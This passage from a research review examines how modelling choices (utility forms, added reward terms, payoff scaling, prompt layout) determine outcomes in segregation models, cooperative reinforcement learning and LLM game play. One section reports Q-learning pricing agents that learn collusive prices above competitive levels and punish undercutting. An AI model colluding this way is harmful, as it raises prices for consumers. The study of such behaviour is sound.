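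As a counterexample, Bruch and Mare gave both groups the preferences that black respondents expressed in the Detroit survey. Those respondents also favoured mixed neighbourhoods but were fairly indifferent across a wide range of them. The index of dissimilarity stayed at about 0.1.

The charge is partly fair, since the critics themselves noted that their result no longer holds if the value of a completely uniform neighbourhood is lowered from 0.25 towards zero. But Grauwin and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which similar lopsided peaks led to segregation, so the function was not an unusual choice. The two sides also agreed more than the exchange suggests. The critics' threshold version stayed integrated because a wide range of equally good neighbourhoods can absorb small changes, which is the reason Bruch and Mare gave. Their disagreement about diversity is evidence that the form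 of a utility function can determine the outcome.

### Form and strength together

Bruch and Mare originally compared threshold and linear utility functions with β fixed at 1. This does not isolate the effect of shape, because there is no neutral way to hold the strength of a preference constant while changing its form. Both functions run from 0 to 1, but between neighbourhoods with 45% and 55% of one's own group, desirability differs by 1 under the threshold function and by only 0.1 under the linear one. Agents with linear preferences would need a β ten times as high to respond equally strongly to this difference, and they would then respond ten times as strongly as threshold agents to the difference between 0% and 100%.

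A modeller therefore has to vary the form and the strength together. Running each function over a range of β shows where the form matters, without having to decide which values of β correspond. In the two-neighbourhood model, comparing the functions only at β = 2 would lead a modeller to conclude that segregation needs a threshold, while comparing them only at β = 5 would suggest that the form is irrelevant. The modeller should also vary the length of the runs, since form affects how quickly a city segregates as well as how far.

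Replacing Schelling's threshold with a gradual utility can also increase segregation, the opposite of what Bruch and Mare first reported. *The Varieties of Schelling Model Experience* (Boke, Sorochkin and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 versions of the rules for when and where agents move. In 20 of them, segregation appeared at moderate thresholds but disappeared at high ones. One reason is that if agents insist on, for example, 80% of their own group and will move only to a place that offers it, a randomly mixed city has almost no such places. Hardly anyone can move, so the city stays mixed even though every agent wants a segregated neighborhood. When Boke and colleagues replaced the threshold with a utility that rises gradually up to the demanded share, agents could improve their position step by step, and the city segregated. Roy and Sen (2015), in *Continuous utility factor in segregation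 models*, likewise found much larger clusters when agents used the actual value of a continuous utility than when they used only its sign.

Segregation doesn't require a utility function. *Symmetric preferences, asymmetric outcomes* (van Dissel, Pham and Merbis, 2026) models residents who arrive and leave at fixed rates that depend on who lives next door. Similar residents cluster whenever the processes that favour similar neighbours run faster than those that favour different ones. The modeller still has to choose the rates, but none of them involves a threshold.

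The exponential choice rule is itself a modelling assumption. *Socioeconomic agents as active matter in nonequilibrium Sakoda-Schelling models* (2023) adopts it "for lack of a more plausible decision rule", with the expectation that other S-shaped rules would give similar results. Language models make the form and strength of preferences harder to see. In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) gave simulated households their preferences as sentences, which specify neither a curve nor a β. They found that an aversion to being in the minority widened the gap between the rates at which white and black households left, while a preference for integration narrowed it.

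Even varying the threshold alone can mislead. *Absence of critical scaling in the Schelling segregation model* (2026) shows that with eight neighbours, segregation changes only in jumps at particular thresholds. An agent with at most eight neighbours cannot have a share of similar neighbours between three sevenths and half. Requiring at least 43% is therefore the same rule as requiring at least 50%, and a modeller who tried both would get identical runs without testing the effect of a different threshold.

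## Do trained agents discover cooperation, or are they paid for it?

Schelling's residents followed a rule that he had written down. Nobody writes such a rule for agents trained by reinforcement learning, so if they end up sharing or taking turns, it is tempting to say that they discovered cooperation. Whether they did depends on what the modeller rewarded. In much of this research the reward has two parts:

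total reward = environment reward + w × added term

The environment reward is the reward the game itself gives, such as one point for each apple an agent collects. The added term depends on something else the modeller wants to influence the agent's behaviour, such as the other agents' rewards, and the weight w sets how much it counts. There can be several added terms. The learning algorithm receives only the total, so a point from an added term has the same effect on learning as a point from an apple.

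### Apples and wolves

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), an influential early study, trained pairs of agents in two simple video games without adding extra terms to their rewards. In Gathering, agents earn a point per apple and can fire a beam at each other. Two hits remove a rival from the game for a while, but hitting earns no points. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often if apples were scarce or removal lasted a long time, and less if apples were plentiful. They learned to be aggressive because it left them more apples, not because aggression was itself rewarded.

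In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey, and each wolf close to the prey when it is captured earns a reward, which is larger if both are there. Leibo and colleagues justify this bonus by saying that two wolves can better protect a carcass from scavengers. But the bonus directly rewards wolves for being together at the capture, and the larger it was, the more often they hunted as a pair. So an environment's reward can also include an incentive to cooperate. The wolves still had to learn how to earn the bonus. Some met up before hunting, while others found the prey first and waited for their partner.

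Designers of games like these don't specify T, R, P and S directly, so Leibo and colleagues estimated them by training more and less cooperative agents under different conditions, pairing them up and averaging what they earned. Both games produced prisoner's dilemmas. Yet a larger neural network made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. The larger network helped with the harder skill in each game, and the four payoffs can't capture that this skill was aiming the beam in Gathering but coordinating a hunt in Wolfpack.

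### What envy and guilt pay for

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) added terms to the reward in two five-agent games that later studies have often reused. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, and never grow back in an area that agents have stripped bare. Agents rewarded only for apples did badly in both games.

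The added terms come from a model of human fairness by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. With N agents, agent i receives

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

where rᵢ is its own environment reward and the sums run over all the other agents j. The coefficient α sets a charge for earning less than others, which Hughes and colleagues loosely call envy, and β sets a charge for earning more, which they call guilt. Because agents pick apples at different times, the program compares running totals in which older rewards gradually fade.

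Guilt lowers the reward for exploiting others. In Axelrod's matrix, an agent that defects on a cooperator earns 5 while the other earns 0, so the defection is worth 5 − 5β, where β is the weight on guilt. Mutual cooperation earns each agent 3, so cooperating with a cooperator is at least as good as defecting if β is 0.4 or more.

Envy makes things worse in that matrix, because it lowers the payoff for being exploited from 0 to −5α. It can help only if agents can act against those who are ahead, as they can in Cleanup and Harvest, where an agent can give up 1 point to fine another 50. Suppose α is 5, one rival is 10 points ahead and the other three agents are level. Envy then takes 12.5 points off the agent's reward. Fining the rival removes that penalty, but the agent loses 1 point for the fine and 3.75 for now being slightly behind the other three. It still comes out well ahead, so the α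 term in effect rewards agents for punishing.

Hughes and colleagues tested the guilt and envy terms separately. In Cleanup, guilt worked well, with two of the five agents doing most of the cleaning, but only if most of the group had the term, since agents without it could exploit those with it. Envy didn't help there. In Harvest, guilt helped a little and envy helped much more, even when only one agent in five had it, although the group lost a great deal of reward to fines. The benefit disappeared when the researchers delayed the added reward, which supports their explanation that the terms work by giving agents prompt feedback about harm that would otherwise show up much later.

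They also defended adding such terms. Training agents to maximise the group's total reward, they wrote, "assumes away the problem of emergent altruism". Inequity aversion is a hypothesis about what individuals care about, and experiments with people give it some support. In the dictator game, where one person decides how much of a sum to give to a stranger, most people give between 10% and 50%. Guilty agents in a video-game version also gave apples away, although this could only reduce their own supply.

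This is a good defence of the claim that inequity-averse agents cooperate in certain games. The paper attributes the cooperation to the added term and names it in the title. The same runs would not support a claim that self-interested agents learn to cooperate. They also don't show that people are averse enough to inequity to get the same result, because Hughes and colleagues tried a range of values for α and β and reported the strongest results at α = 5 and β = 0.05.

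### The given and the effective matrix

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, borrow a useful distinction from social psychology. The given matrix contains the payoffs set by the rules of the game. The effective matrix contains the same outcomes as a player values them, after taking into account what the other player gets. With Axelrod's payoffs, a pure altruist, who values only the other's payoff, and a pure competitor, who values the difference between the two, would see these games:

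| You, other | Given payoff | Altruist | Competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| Defect, cooperate | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Defect, defect | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Altruists do better by cooperating whatever the other player does, so they face no dilemma. A paper's description of its agents as playing a prisoner's dilemma may fit only the given matrix, while the agents learn from the effective matrix.

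McKee and colleagues gave each agent a target for how rewards should be distributed, expressed as an angle. At 0° all the reward goes to the agent itself, at 45° the agent earns the same as the others do on average, and at 90° all the reward goes to the others. The agent receives its environment reward minus w times the gap between the target angle and the actual one. For each game, the researchers chose the w that gave groups of altruists the highest total reward.

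Their headline result is that populations with diverse targets do better than uniform ones. The median agent earned 27.8 rather than 15.8 in a version of Harvest, and 14.4 rather than 4.2 in Cleanup. But the payoffs offer another explanation. The average total rewards included the following:

| Population | Average target | Harvest | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 45° | 666 | 1 |
| Diverse | 45° | 764 | 6 |
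| Diverse | 75° | 1,168 | 1,939 |
| Uniform | 90° | 1,553 | 564 |

McKee and colleagues trained uniform populations only at 0°, 45° and 90°, so the diverse 75° populations that did so well in Cleanup differ from the uniform 90° ones in both average target and diversity. At 45°, where the averages match, diversity made little difference. Among the diverse populations, a wider spread of targets helped somewhat in Harvest when the average was high, but had no clear effect in Cleanup.

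In the uniform 90° populations, a few agents ended up with most of the reward, because the agents could not all give everything away. A target of 75° leaves agents some reason to collect apples themselves, which might be enough to explain the improvement. Training a uniform population at 75° would test this.

### Paid in training, unpaid in the test

In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) added other agents' payoffs to each agent's reward during training and removed them for the test. In each training episode, the program divides the agents into random groups and makes each agent's reward a randomly weighted average of its own payoff and those of its group. Agents observe these weights with noise, and the amount of noise differs for each agent. In the test, each agent's reward is only its own payoff, and agents observe this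 without noise.

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with T = 4, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −2, agents trained without sharing always defected. Agents trained with sharing cooperated with one another and defected more against a programmed defector than against a programmed cooperator.

In three out of eight episodes, the training rewards an agent more for cooperating than for defecting, whatever its partner does. If an agent gives weight s to its partner's payoff and 1 − s to its own, exploiting a cooperator yields 4 − 6s and cooperating with one yields 2, so cooperating is better once s is above one third. The same threshold applies against a defector. Two agents share a group in half the episodes, and s is above one third in three quarters of those.

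Such payments alone might be expected to produce agents that cooperate with everyone. Baker attributes the reciprocity to uncertainty, arguing that agents who don't know whether a partner is friend or foe have to respond to how it behaves. Several ablations support this:

| Training in the repeated prisoner's dilemma | Result in the selfish test |
|---|---|
| Different noise levels and readings | Cooperation and reciprocity |
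| Same noise level, different readings | Cooperation, often even with a constant defector |
| Same noise level, same readings | Defection |
| Equal sharing within groups, no noise | No reciprocity |

In Harvest and Cleanup, however, Baker found that uncertainty did not matter and that random sharing was enough. The reward terms seem to explain the cooperation in those games, whereas cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma also requires the uncertainty.

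Two of the four reviewers for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, considered the work ground-breaking, and two remained unconvinced. The senior reviewer who summed up the discussion thought the paper deserved acceptance but lacked a theoretical justification and a thorough test of the method's robustness. One of the enthusiastic reviewers asked why cooperation should survive among agents who know they are selfish. Other reviewers complained that Baker had compared the method only with selfish training and had tried only one payoff matrix in the repeated prisoner's dilemma (NeurIPS has published the reviews online).

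In a reply also published by NeurIPS, Baker suggests that cooperation survives because some training episodes pair a selfish agent with a partner unsure of its own preferences. Baker says there was no obvious rival method to compare, since no other had produced both reciprocity and team formation. According to the reply, the payoff matrix was the first one Baker tried, and other payoffs should only change how much agents must value the future for cooperation to be an equilibrium.

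That last argument is weak, because the selfishly trained agents had the same equilibria available and never reached them. A better argument is that training would reward cooperation under other payoffs too. Under the usual condition 2R > T + S, cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator whenever s is at least one half, as it is in a quarter of all episodes. The result would therefore plausibly hold with other matrices, but only further runs could confirm it. The test also doesn't show whether agents would keep cooperating if they went on learning from selfish rewards.

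### Reputation and rewards that change

Ren, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to separating a mechanism from its payment. They placed 400 agents on a grid, where each plays its four neighbours and then rates them. An agent's reputation, between 0 and 1, is a running average of the ratings it receives. Its reward is

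b × payoff + (1 − b) × reputation × payoff

so an agent with a perfect reputation keeps its whole payoff, while one with a reputation of zero keeps only the fraction b. Agents learn for themselves whom to rate highly, but the modeller decides that a good rating pays.

Setting b to 1 removes the payment while letting agents still see reputations. With R = 1 and P = 0, the share of agents cooperating after training was:

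| Game | T, S | No reputation | Reputation seen but not paid | Reputation seen and paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild prisoner's dilemma | 1.1, −0.1 | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| Harder prisoner's dilemma | 1.3, −0.3 | 0% | 0% | 98% |

Information alone was nearly enough for cooperation in the mild dilemma and useless in the harder one. It was also enough in all four snowdrift games and stag hunts that Ren and colleagues tried. Whether a study attributed cooperation to reputation as information or to the payment could therefore depend on which dilemma it reported. The comparison omits the condition in which reputation affects rewards but agents can't see it, which a full two-by-two ablation would include. Ren and colleagues also varied the penalty for rating a neighbour differently from others, and found that a small penalty worked best.

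*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to added reward terms when the environment reward changes. In one earlier method, agents reward each other with tokens of a fixed value x. Cooperation requires x to be at least as large as both P − S and (T − R)/3. In the paper's example, with T = 0, R = −1, P = −2 and S = −3, the minimum is 1, which is also the value the earlier method used. Multiplying all the payoffs by ten leaves the original game's equilibria unchanged but raises the minimum to 10, so a token of 1 is no longer enough. The weight in McKee and colleagues' reward has a similar problem, because making every apple worth ten points increases the environment reward tenfold but leaves the angles unchanged.

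Altmann and colleagues instead have agents exchange the differences between their rewards, which scale with the payoffs. An agent that did at least as well as it expected sends its reward to its neighbour, which sends back the gap between that reward and the neighbour's own recent average. Once those averages settle, a defector facing a cooperator receives S and the cooperator receives T. Cooperating is then the better choice in every prisoner's dilemma, because R is larger than S and T is larger than P. In a test where the scale of the rewards drifted during training, these agents kept cooperating, while two earlier incentive methods deteriorated.

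The main comparison is between whole methods, including learners with no incentives, which defect. This is enough to show that the exchange leads to cooperation. An appendix to the full paper compares versions that use current or average rewards, but the short conference version (Altmann and colleagues) reports no ablation of components such as the rule for when to announce a reward. In any case, cooperation in the basic game follows from swapping T and S. The agents contribute by learning to respond to the new payoffs, which is harder in the more complex games.

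### How much help does a game need?

Some dilemmas take much less payment to resolve than others. Roesch, Leonardos and Du (2024), in *The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas*, apply a measure that the computer scientists Krzysztof Apt and Guido Schäfer had developed. Suppose every agent receives its own payoff plus w times the total payoff of both players. Mutual cooperation is then worth R + 2wR to each, and defecting on a cooperator is worth T + w(T + S). The smallest w that makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium is

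w = (T − R)/(2R − T − S)

Multiplying all the payoffs by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change this value. (Roesch and colleagues print the formula without S, which gives the same answer only when S is 0.) For the prisoner's dilemmas in this literature it comes to:

| Source of the payoffs | T, R, P, S | Smallest w | Partner's share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
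| Axelrod | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 2 | 40% |
| Baker | 4, 2, 0, −2 | 1 | 33% |
| Altmann and colleagues | 0, −1, −2, −3 | 1 | 33% |
| Leibo and colleagues' textbook example | 4, 3, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 25% |
| Ren and colleagues, harder | 1.3, 1, 0, −0.3 | 0.3 | 19% |
| Ren and colleagues, mild | 1.1, 1, 0, −0.1 | 0.1 | 8% |

Lowering T from 5 to 4 in Axelrod's matrix cuts the necessary weight from 2 to 0.5. Even the harder of Ren and colleagues' two dilemmas requires a far smaller weight than Axelrod's, so "cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma" can describe results of very different difficulty.

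The measure guarantees that mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, but not that agents will reach it. If T is 3.5 in Axelrod's matrix, a w of 0.2 is enough to make mutual cooperation an equilibrium, but mutual defection is also an equilibrium at that weight, and agents who start out defecting may never stop.

*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) develops a related measure for video games, whose payoffs can't be read off a matrix. Each agent keeps a share of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. The self-interest level is the largest share agents can keep while still preferring to cooperate whatever the others do. In Axelrod's game it is 60%. To estimate it in video games, Willis and colleagues first trained agents selfishly, then gradually made them share more until their total reward was about as high as it would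 get.

In the seven-agent version of Harvest, that point came when agents kept between 29% and 33% of their own reward, and in Clean Up, between 25% and 29%. Equal sharing would leave each agent with 14%, so both games require a lot of reward sharing. At 29%, an agent values its own apple only about two and a half times as much as an apple picked by any one of the others. These estimates also depend on the training, since agents that had not first learned selfish habits in a group could cooperate while keeping somewhat more of their reward.

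The third game, Externality Mushrooms, turned out not to be a social dilemma, because selfish agents do better by eating green mushrooms than red ones. A red mushroom rewards only the agent that eats it, while a green one gives twice the reward, split among all five agents. Red gives the eater more at first, but eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, and an agent eventually gains from the green mushrooms that others eat. Selfish agents failed to learn to choose green unless Willis and colleagues introduced the other players gradually. If a modeller had added a reward for sharing and then seen agents switch to green, the reward would have seemed to resolve a dilemma, even though the agents had only needed to learn that green was better for them.

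### Sellers who are paid only in profit

The best-known example of agents learning to cooperate without an added reward term comes from economics, and in this case the cooperation harms everyone else. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated sellers that set prices by Q-learning and were rewarded only with their own profit. The sellers couldn't communicate, but they could see the prices from the previous period. They learned to charge well above the competitive price. When the researchers forced one seller to undercut its rival, the rival cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to high prices. This looks like collusion sustained by the threat of punishment.

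These sellers were not rewarded for colluding, so critics have focused on how they learn. An ordinary Q-learner updates its estimate only for the price it has just charged. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, compared this with sellers that also work out what they would have earned at other prices. When sellers gave no weight to future profits, those that considered other prices charged competitive prices, while ordinary Q-learners could end up close to the monopoly price. Punishment can't deter a seller that ignores the future, so those high prices must have another cause. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, argue that such outcomes can arise because the algorithms explore too little to learn that a lower price would earn them more.

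Calvano and colleagues could point to the punishment in their original runs, and to prices falling when sellers cared less about the future, as the theory of collusion predicts. In a later paper, *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine or Spurious?* (2023), they accepted that Q-learners sometimes settle on high prices even where collusion is impossible or can't be an equilibrium, which they call spurious collusion. They maintain that the algorithms can also learn genuine collusion, and that how much and how they explore affects which kind appears. A high price is therefore not enough to show collusion, even when the reward is plain profit. Researchers also need to check whether undercutting would have been profitable, given how the rival responds.

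## Do language-model agents act on the payoffs they are given?

A Q-learner necessarily responds to its reward, because the reward directly updates its table of estimates. A language model's payoffs are just a few numbers in a prompt, next to a story, a goal and often a description of the agent's character, and nothing in the program makes the model use them. We therefore need to check whether the agents acted on the payoffs before asking whether the payoffs built in a result.

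### One game at ten scales

Rescaling the payoffs doesn't change the game, so in theory it shouldn't change behaviour. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested this on five commercial models.

Each model played a copy of itself for ten rounds, and the prompt announced the number of rounds in advance. The story was a criminal interrogation. The payoffs were penalties, and the prompt told each agent to keep its total as low as possible:

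| Your penalty | Partner picks Option B | Partner picks Option A |
|---|---|---|
| **You pick Option B (cooperate)** | 2 | 10 |
| **You pick Option A (defect)** | 0 | 6 |

Han and colleagues multiplied these penalties by ten numbers, from 0.01 to 1,000. At the smallest scale the prompt listed penalties of 0, 0.02, 0.06 and 0.1, and at the largest 0, 2,000, 6,000 and 10,000. They ran the game in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic, and told each agent either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". They repeated every combination ten times, for a total of 10,000 games and 200,000 decisions.

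The percentage of decisions that were cooperative came out as follows:

| Model | ×0.01 | ×1 | ×10 | ×1,000 | Highest minus lowest, all ten scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.7 | 45.2 | 43.5 | 40.1 | 8.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8 | 57.6 | 63.3 | 65.3 | 24.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79.2 | 77.4 | 75.4 | 68.2 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 47.6 | 41.6 | 42.2 | 41.1 | 9.5 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4 | 80.9 | 87.7 | 86.5 | 63.6 |

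The gap in the last column would be above zero even if scale had no effect, because ten noisy averages are never identical. Han and colleagues therefore shuffled the scale labels among the games 2,000 times and recalculated the gap each time. No shuffle produced a gap as large as the real one for four of the models, and only a handful did for Claude.

As the penalties grew, GPT cooperated more and Qwen somewhat less. The average across all five models changed by only 15 points, and three of the models each changed by more than that, so a study that reported only the average would have understated the effect.

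These shifts are hard to read as a response to higher stakes. Grok cooperated in 88% of its decisions at a scale of 10, 65% at 100 and 87% at 1,000. The models also did not behave like agents under the Fermi rule, where raising payoffs has the same effect as reducing noise. Han and colleagues calculated that under this rule, as the scale rises, unconditional defection takes over a population of simple strategies playing the same game. Among the language models, the share of play that most resembled unconditional defection fell from 44% at the smallest scale to 28% at the largest, mainly because of GPT and Grok.

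As Han and colleagues point out, the prediction of no change assumes an agent that cares only about the penalties and is unaffected by how the numbers are written. The results show that these models, with these prompts, did not meet both conditions.

### One line about character

For some models, the prompt's line about the agent's character affected cooperation far more than the size of the penalties did. Averaged over all penalty scales, Qwen cooperated in 80% of decisions when the prompt called it selfish and in 7% when the prompt called it cooperative. Multiplying the penalties by 100,000 never changed its overall cooperation rate by as much as 10 percentage points.

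Han and colleagues suggest that the story confused Qwen. A suspect under interrogation can cooperate with a partner in crime or with the police, and a model that reads "cooperate" in the second sense will pick the option that the payoff table counts as defection. The penalties should have resolved the ambiguity, since they show which option helps the other player, but evidently they didn't for Qwen or for Grok, which also cooperated more as a "selfish" agent at every scale.

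In the other three models, the effect of the character line depended on the size of the numbers. The table gives the cooperation rate of "cooperative" agents minus that of "selfish" ones, in percentage points:

| Model | Scales 0.01 and 0.1 | Scales 0.25 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | −91 | −68 |
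| Grok 4.20 | −44 | −30 |

At the two smallest scales, no penalty in the prompt is larger than 1. Claude's overall cooperation rate hardly changed between the scales of 0.1 and 0.25, from 38% to 37%, because two large changes offset each other. The rate for "cooperative" agents rose from about 26% to 47%, while the rate for "selfish" agents fell from about 50% to 27%. Claude had the smallest overall gap of the five models, so someone looking only at overall rates could easily have concluded that it was insensitive to scale.

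It is unclear why fractions have this effect. The story and the character line stay the same while the penalties shrink, so the words may gain influence relative to the numbers. Models also split a number like 0.06 into different tokens, the text fragments they process, and rarely encounter payoffs that small. Han and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the numbers' size from that of their formatting. In Gemini, writing the same penalties with three decimal places instead of two changed cooperation by about 1 point, whereas changing the scale from 0.1 to 1, with three decimal places throughout, changed it by almost 10. The extra zeros therefore don't explain the effect, at least in that model.

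They doubt that the models simply imitate people. In experiments with real money, raising the stakes usually has a modest effect, which appears when the sums are large relative to people's income. Nobody would expect people to act differently under a penalty of 6 than under one of 0.06.

### Penalties to maximise

The Arabic and Chinese prompts listed the four outcomes as penalties, like the other prompts, but mistakenly asked the agent to maximise its reward. Han and colleagues had taken the prompts from FAIRGAME, a framework for testing language models in games, and kept its faults so that their experiment would match the published version.

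The fault could reverse the game if an agent takes the numbers as a reward to maximise. Option B would then earn 10 rather than 6 if the partner picks Option A, and 2 rather than 0 if the partner picks Option B. A purely selfish agent would always pick Option B, and the study would record it as fully cooperative.

There is no evidence that all the models interpreted the prompt this way. Averaged over the scales, Claude picked Option B more often in Chinese (57%) than in English (41%), but Grok picked it less often in Chinese (60%) than in English (about 73%). Still, it is hard to tell what a cooperation rate measures when the prompt contradicts itself.

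Han and colleagues treat the five languages as five different prompts and don't attribute the differences between them to language. They argue that comparing scales within a language is still valid, because the faulty sentence was the same at every scale. If we leave out the two languages with the faulty sentence and average the published rates for English, French and Vietnamese, the gap between the highest and lowest scale is about 71 points for Grok, 27 for Gemini, 19 for GPT, 12 for Qwen and 4 for Claude. The faulty prompts therefore don't explain the effect of scale, except perhaps in Claude's overall rate.

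The effect of payoff size differed even among the sound prompts. As the payoff scale increased from 0.01 to 1, GPT's cooperation rose from 45% to 86% in English and fell from 75% to 55% in French. A researcher who tested GPT in only one of these languages would have reported a clear effect of payoff size, in a direction that depended on the language.

### Models that worked out the payoffs

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) found much more orderly behavior. The study had nine models play one-shot games, including the prisoner's dilemma, and told them how similar the other player was to them on a scale from 0% to 100%. Without this information, every model except the older GPT-4o defected practically every time, which is the best choice for a player who cares only about its own payoff.

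With the similarity score in the prompt, six of the nine went from never cooperating at 0% to always cooperating at 100%. Their written reasoning often contained an explicit calculation. A model would take the score, b, as the probability that the other player makes the same choice, and assume that the other player defects otherwise. Cooperating is then worth bR + (1 − b)S, while defecting is worth P in both cases. Cooperating is better if

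b > (P − S)/(R − S)

With Axelrod's payoffs the threshold is one third. Multiplying all the payoffs by the same number doesn't change the threshold, because that number cancels out of the formula, so a model that reasons this way should ignore the scale.

Kundu and colleagues also varied the payoffs, and report that the models adapted "quite predictably". The changes agreed with the group's formal theory, in which an agent that considers switching strategy expects similar agents to switch too. The theory compares expected payoffs, so rescaling them doesn't change its predictions either. Exceptions included GPT-5.4 mini, which defected whatever the score, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which cooperated most (70% of the time) at a score of 80% and not at all at 100%.

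It isn't obvious how to reconcile this with the rescaling study. The choice of models can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.20 appear in both. The amount of reasoning probably matters more. For each model, Han and colleagues report about 80,000 output tokens for 40,000 decisions, or two tokens per decision, which is only enough to name an option. Kundu and colleagues' models wrote out their reasoning, and followed the formal theory more closely when they reasoned for longer. Models have to use the numbers to calculate an expected payoff, but may respond to the overall impression of the prompt if they answer immediately.

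Part of the disagreement may also come from the payoff scales each study tested. Most of the large shifts in the rescaling study occurred at fractional payoffs. Between the scales of 1 and 10, no model's cooperation rate moved by more than 7 percentage points, so anyone who multiplied ordinary whole-number payoffs by ten could reasonably have concluded that scale doesn't matter. Kundu and colleagues also collected only ten answers for each decision. If the true rate is 50%, an estimate from ten answers has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, which is too large to detect a shift of 7. And when a model always defects, as most did without a similarity score, changing the scale can't reduce its cooperation any further.

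Researchers could test the first of these explanations by rerunning Han and colleagues' ten scales with models that write out their reasoning. If the shifts disappeared, modellers could avoid much of the problem by letting their agents write out their reasoning before they answer.

### The same payoffs in a different layout

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) did the reverse of a rescaling test, keeping Axelrod's payoffs fixed in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma and changing other parts of the prompt. Their agents' persona, a short description of a character to play, called for a strategic participant who maximises its long-term payoff, looks for exploitable patterns in the opponent's behaviour and stays competitive. They wrote the persona in three versions, as a paragraph of prose, a bulleted list and a table.

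When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, cooperation was 76 percentage points lower with the list than with the prose. In DeepSeek-V3.2 the difference was about 1 point. Ye and colleagues published a fuller comparison in October, in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, with 30 runs per condition. It gives these changes in the cooperation rate, in percentage points:

| Model | From prose to list | From prose to table |
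|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 | −1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 |

When the instructions were laid out as a list instead of prose, cooperation in GPT-5.2 fell from 98% to 23%. The agents also earned about 1.5 points less per round, although both versions included the instruction to maximise their payoff. The payoffs were identical, so the layout alone would have determined whether the results supported a headline that language models cooperate or that they defect.

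The three versions differ slightly in content. The prose asks the agent to seek an advantage "while staying competitive", whereas the list and the table make competitiveness a separate instruction. This difference could fully explain Gemini's results, because the list and the table lowered its cooperation by the same amount. It can't explain the results for GPT-5.2, which cooperated in about 97% of rounds with the table even though the list and the table had nearly the same wording.

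Other changes to the prompt had smaller effects. Describing the two actions as cooperating "fairly" and exploiting the other person raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19 points over the standard description, and had little or no clear effect on the other models. Presenting the history of play as a story instead of a table changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by 6 points and had no statistically significant effect on the other models.

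One description contradicted the payoffs by calling cooperation the "safer" choice and defection the "riskier" one, although a defector always gets at least 1 point and a cooperator may get nothing. If the models had relied on the wording, cooperation should have risen. At least on this point, they did not simply follow the description, since cooperation rose by 3 points in Claude, fell by 7 in DeepSeek, and did not change significantly in the other two models.

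### When the agents play each other

Ye and colleagues also had each model play four simple programs: tit-for-tat, one that always cooperates, one that always defects and one that chooses at random. They could then compare the effect of a persona's layout against a fixed opponent with its effect between two copies of the model. The table shows the size of the change in cooperation, ignoring its direction, with the four programs averaged:

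| Model | Change of layout | Against the programs | Between copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Prose to list | 27 | 75 |
| GPT-5.2 | Prose to table | 59 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Prose to list | 32 | 78 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Prose to table | 43 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Prose to list | 7 | 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Prose to table | 7 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Prose to list | 10 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Prose to table | 6 | 8 |

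Interaction amplified the effect of the list in three models and damped it in DeepSeek. In GPT-5.2 and Claude it amplified the effect of the list but damped the effect of the table, so neither is a fixed property of a model. (DeepSeek's two figures for the table are too close to tell apart.)

Feedback between agents could explain the amplification. If the list makes an agent slightly more likely to defect, its partner, which has the same list, may defect in return, and the two can end up defecting for the rest of the game. This spiral cannot start against three of the four programs, because they never react to what the agent does. Averaging over the programs also limits the effect, because a persona has little room to change how an agent treats an opponent that always defects.

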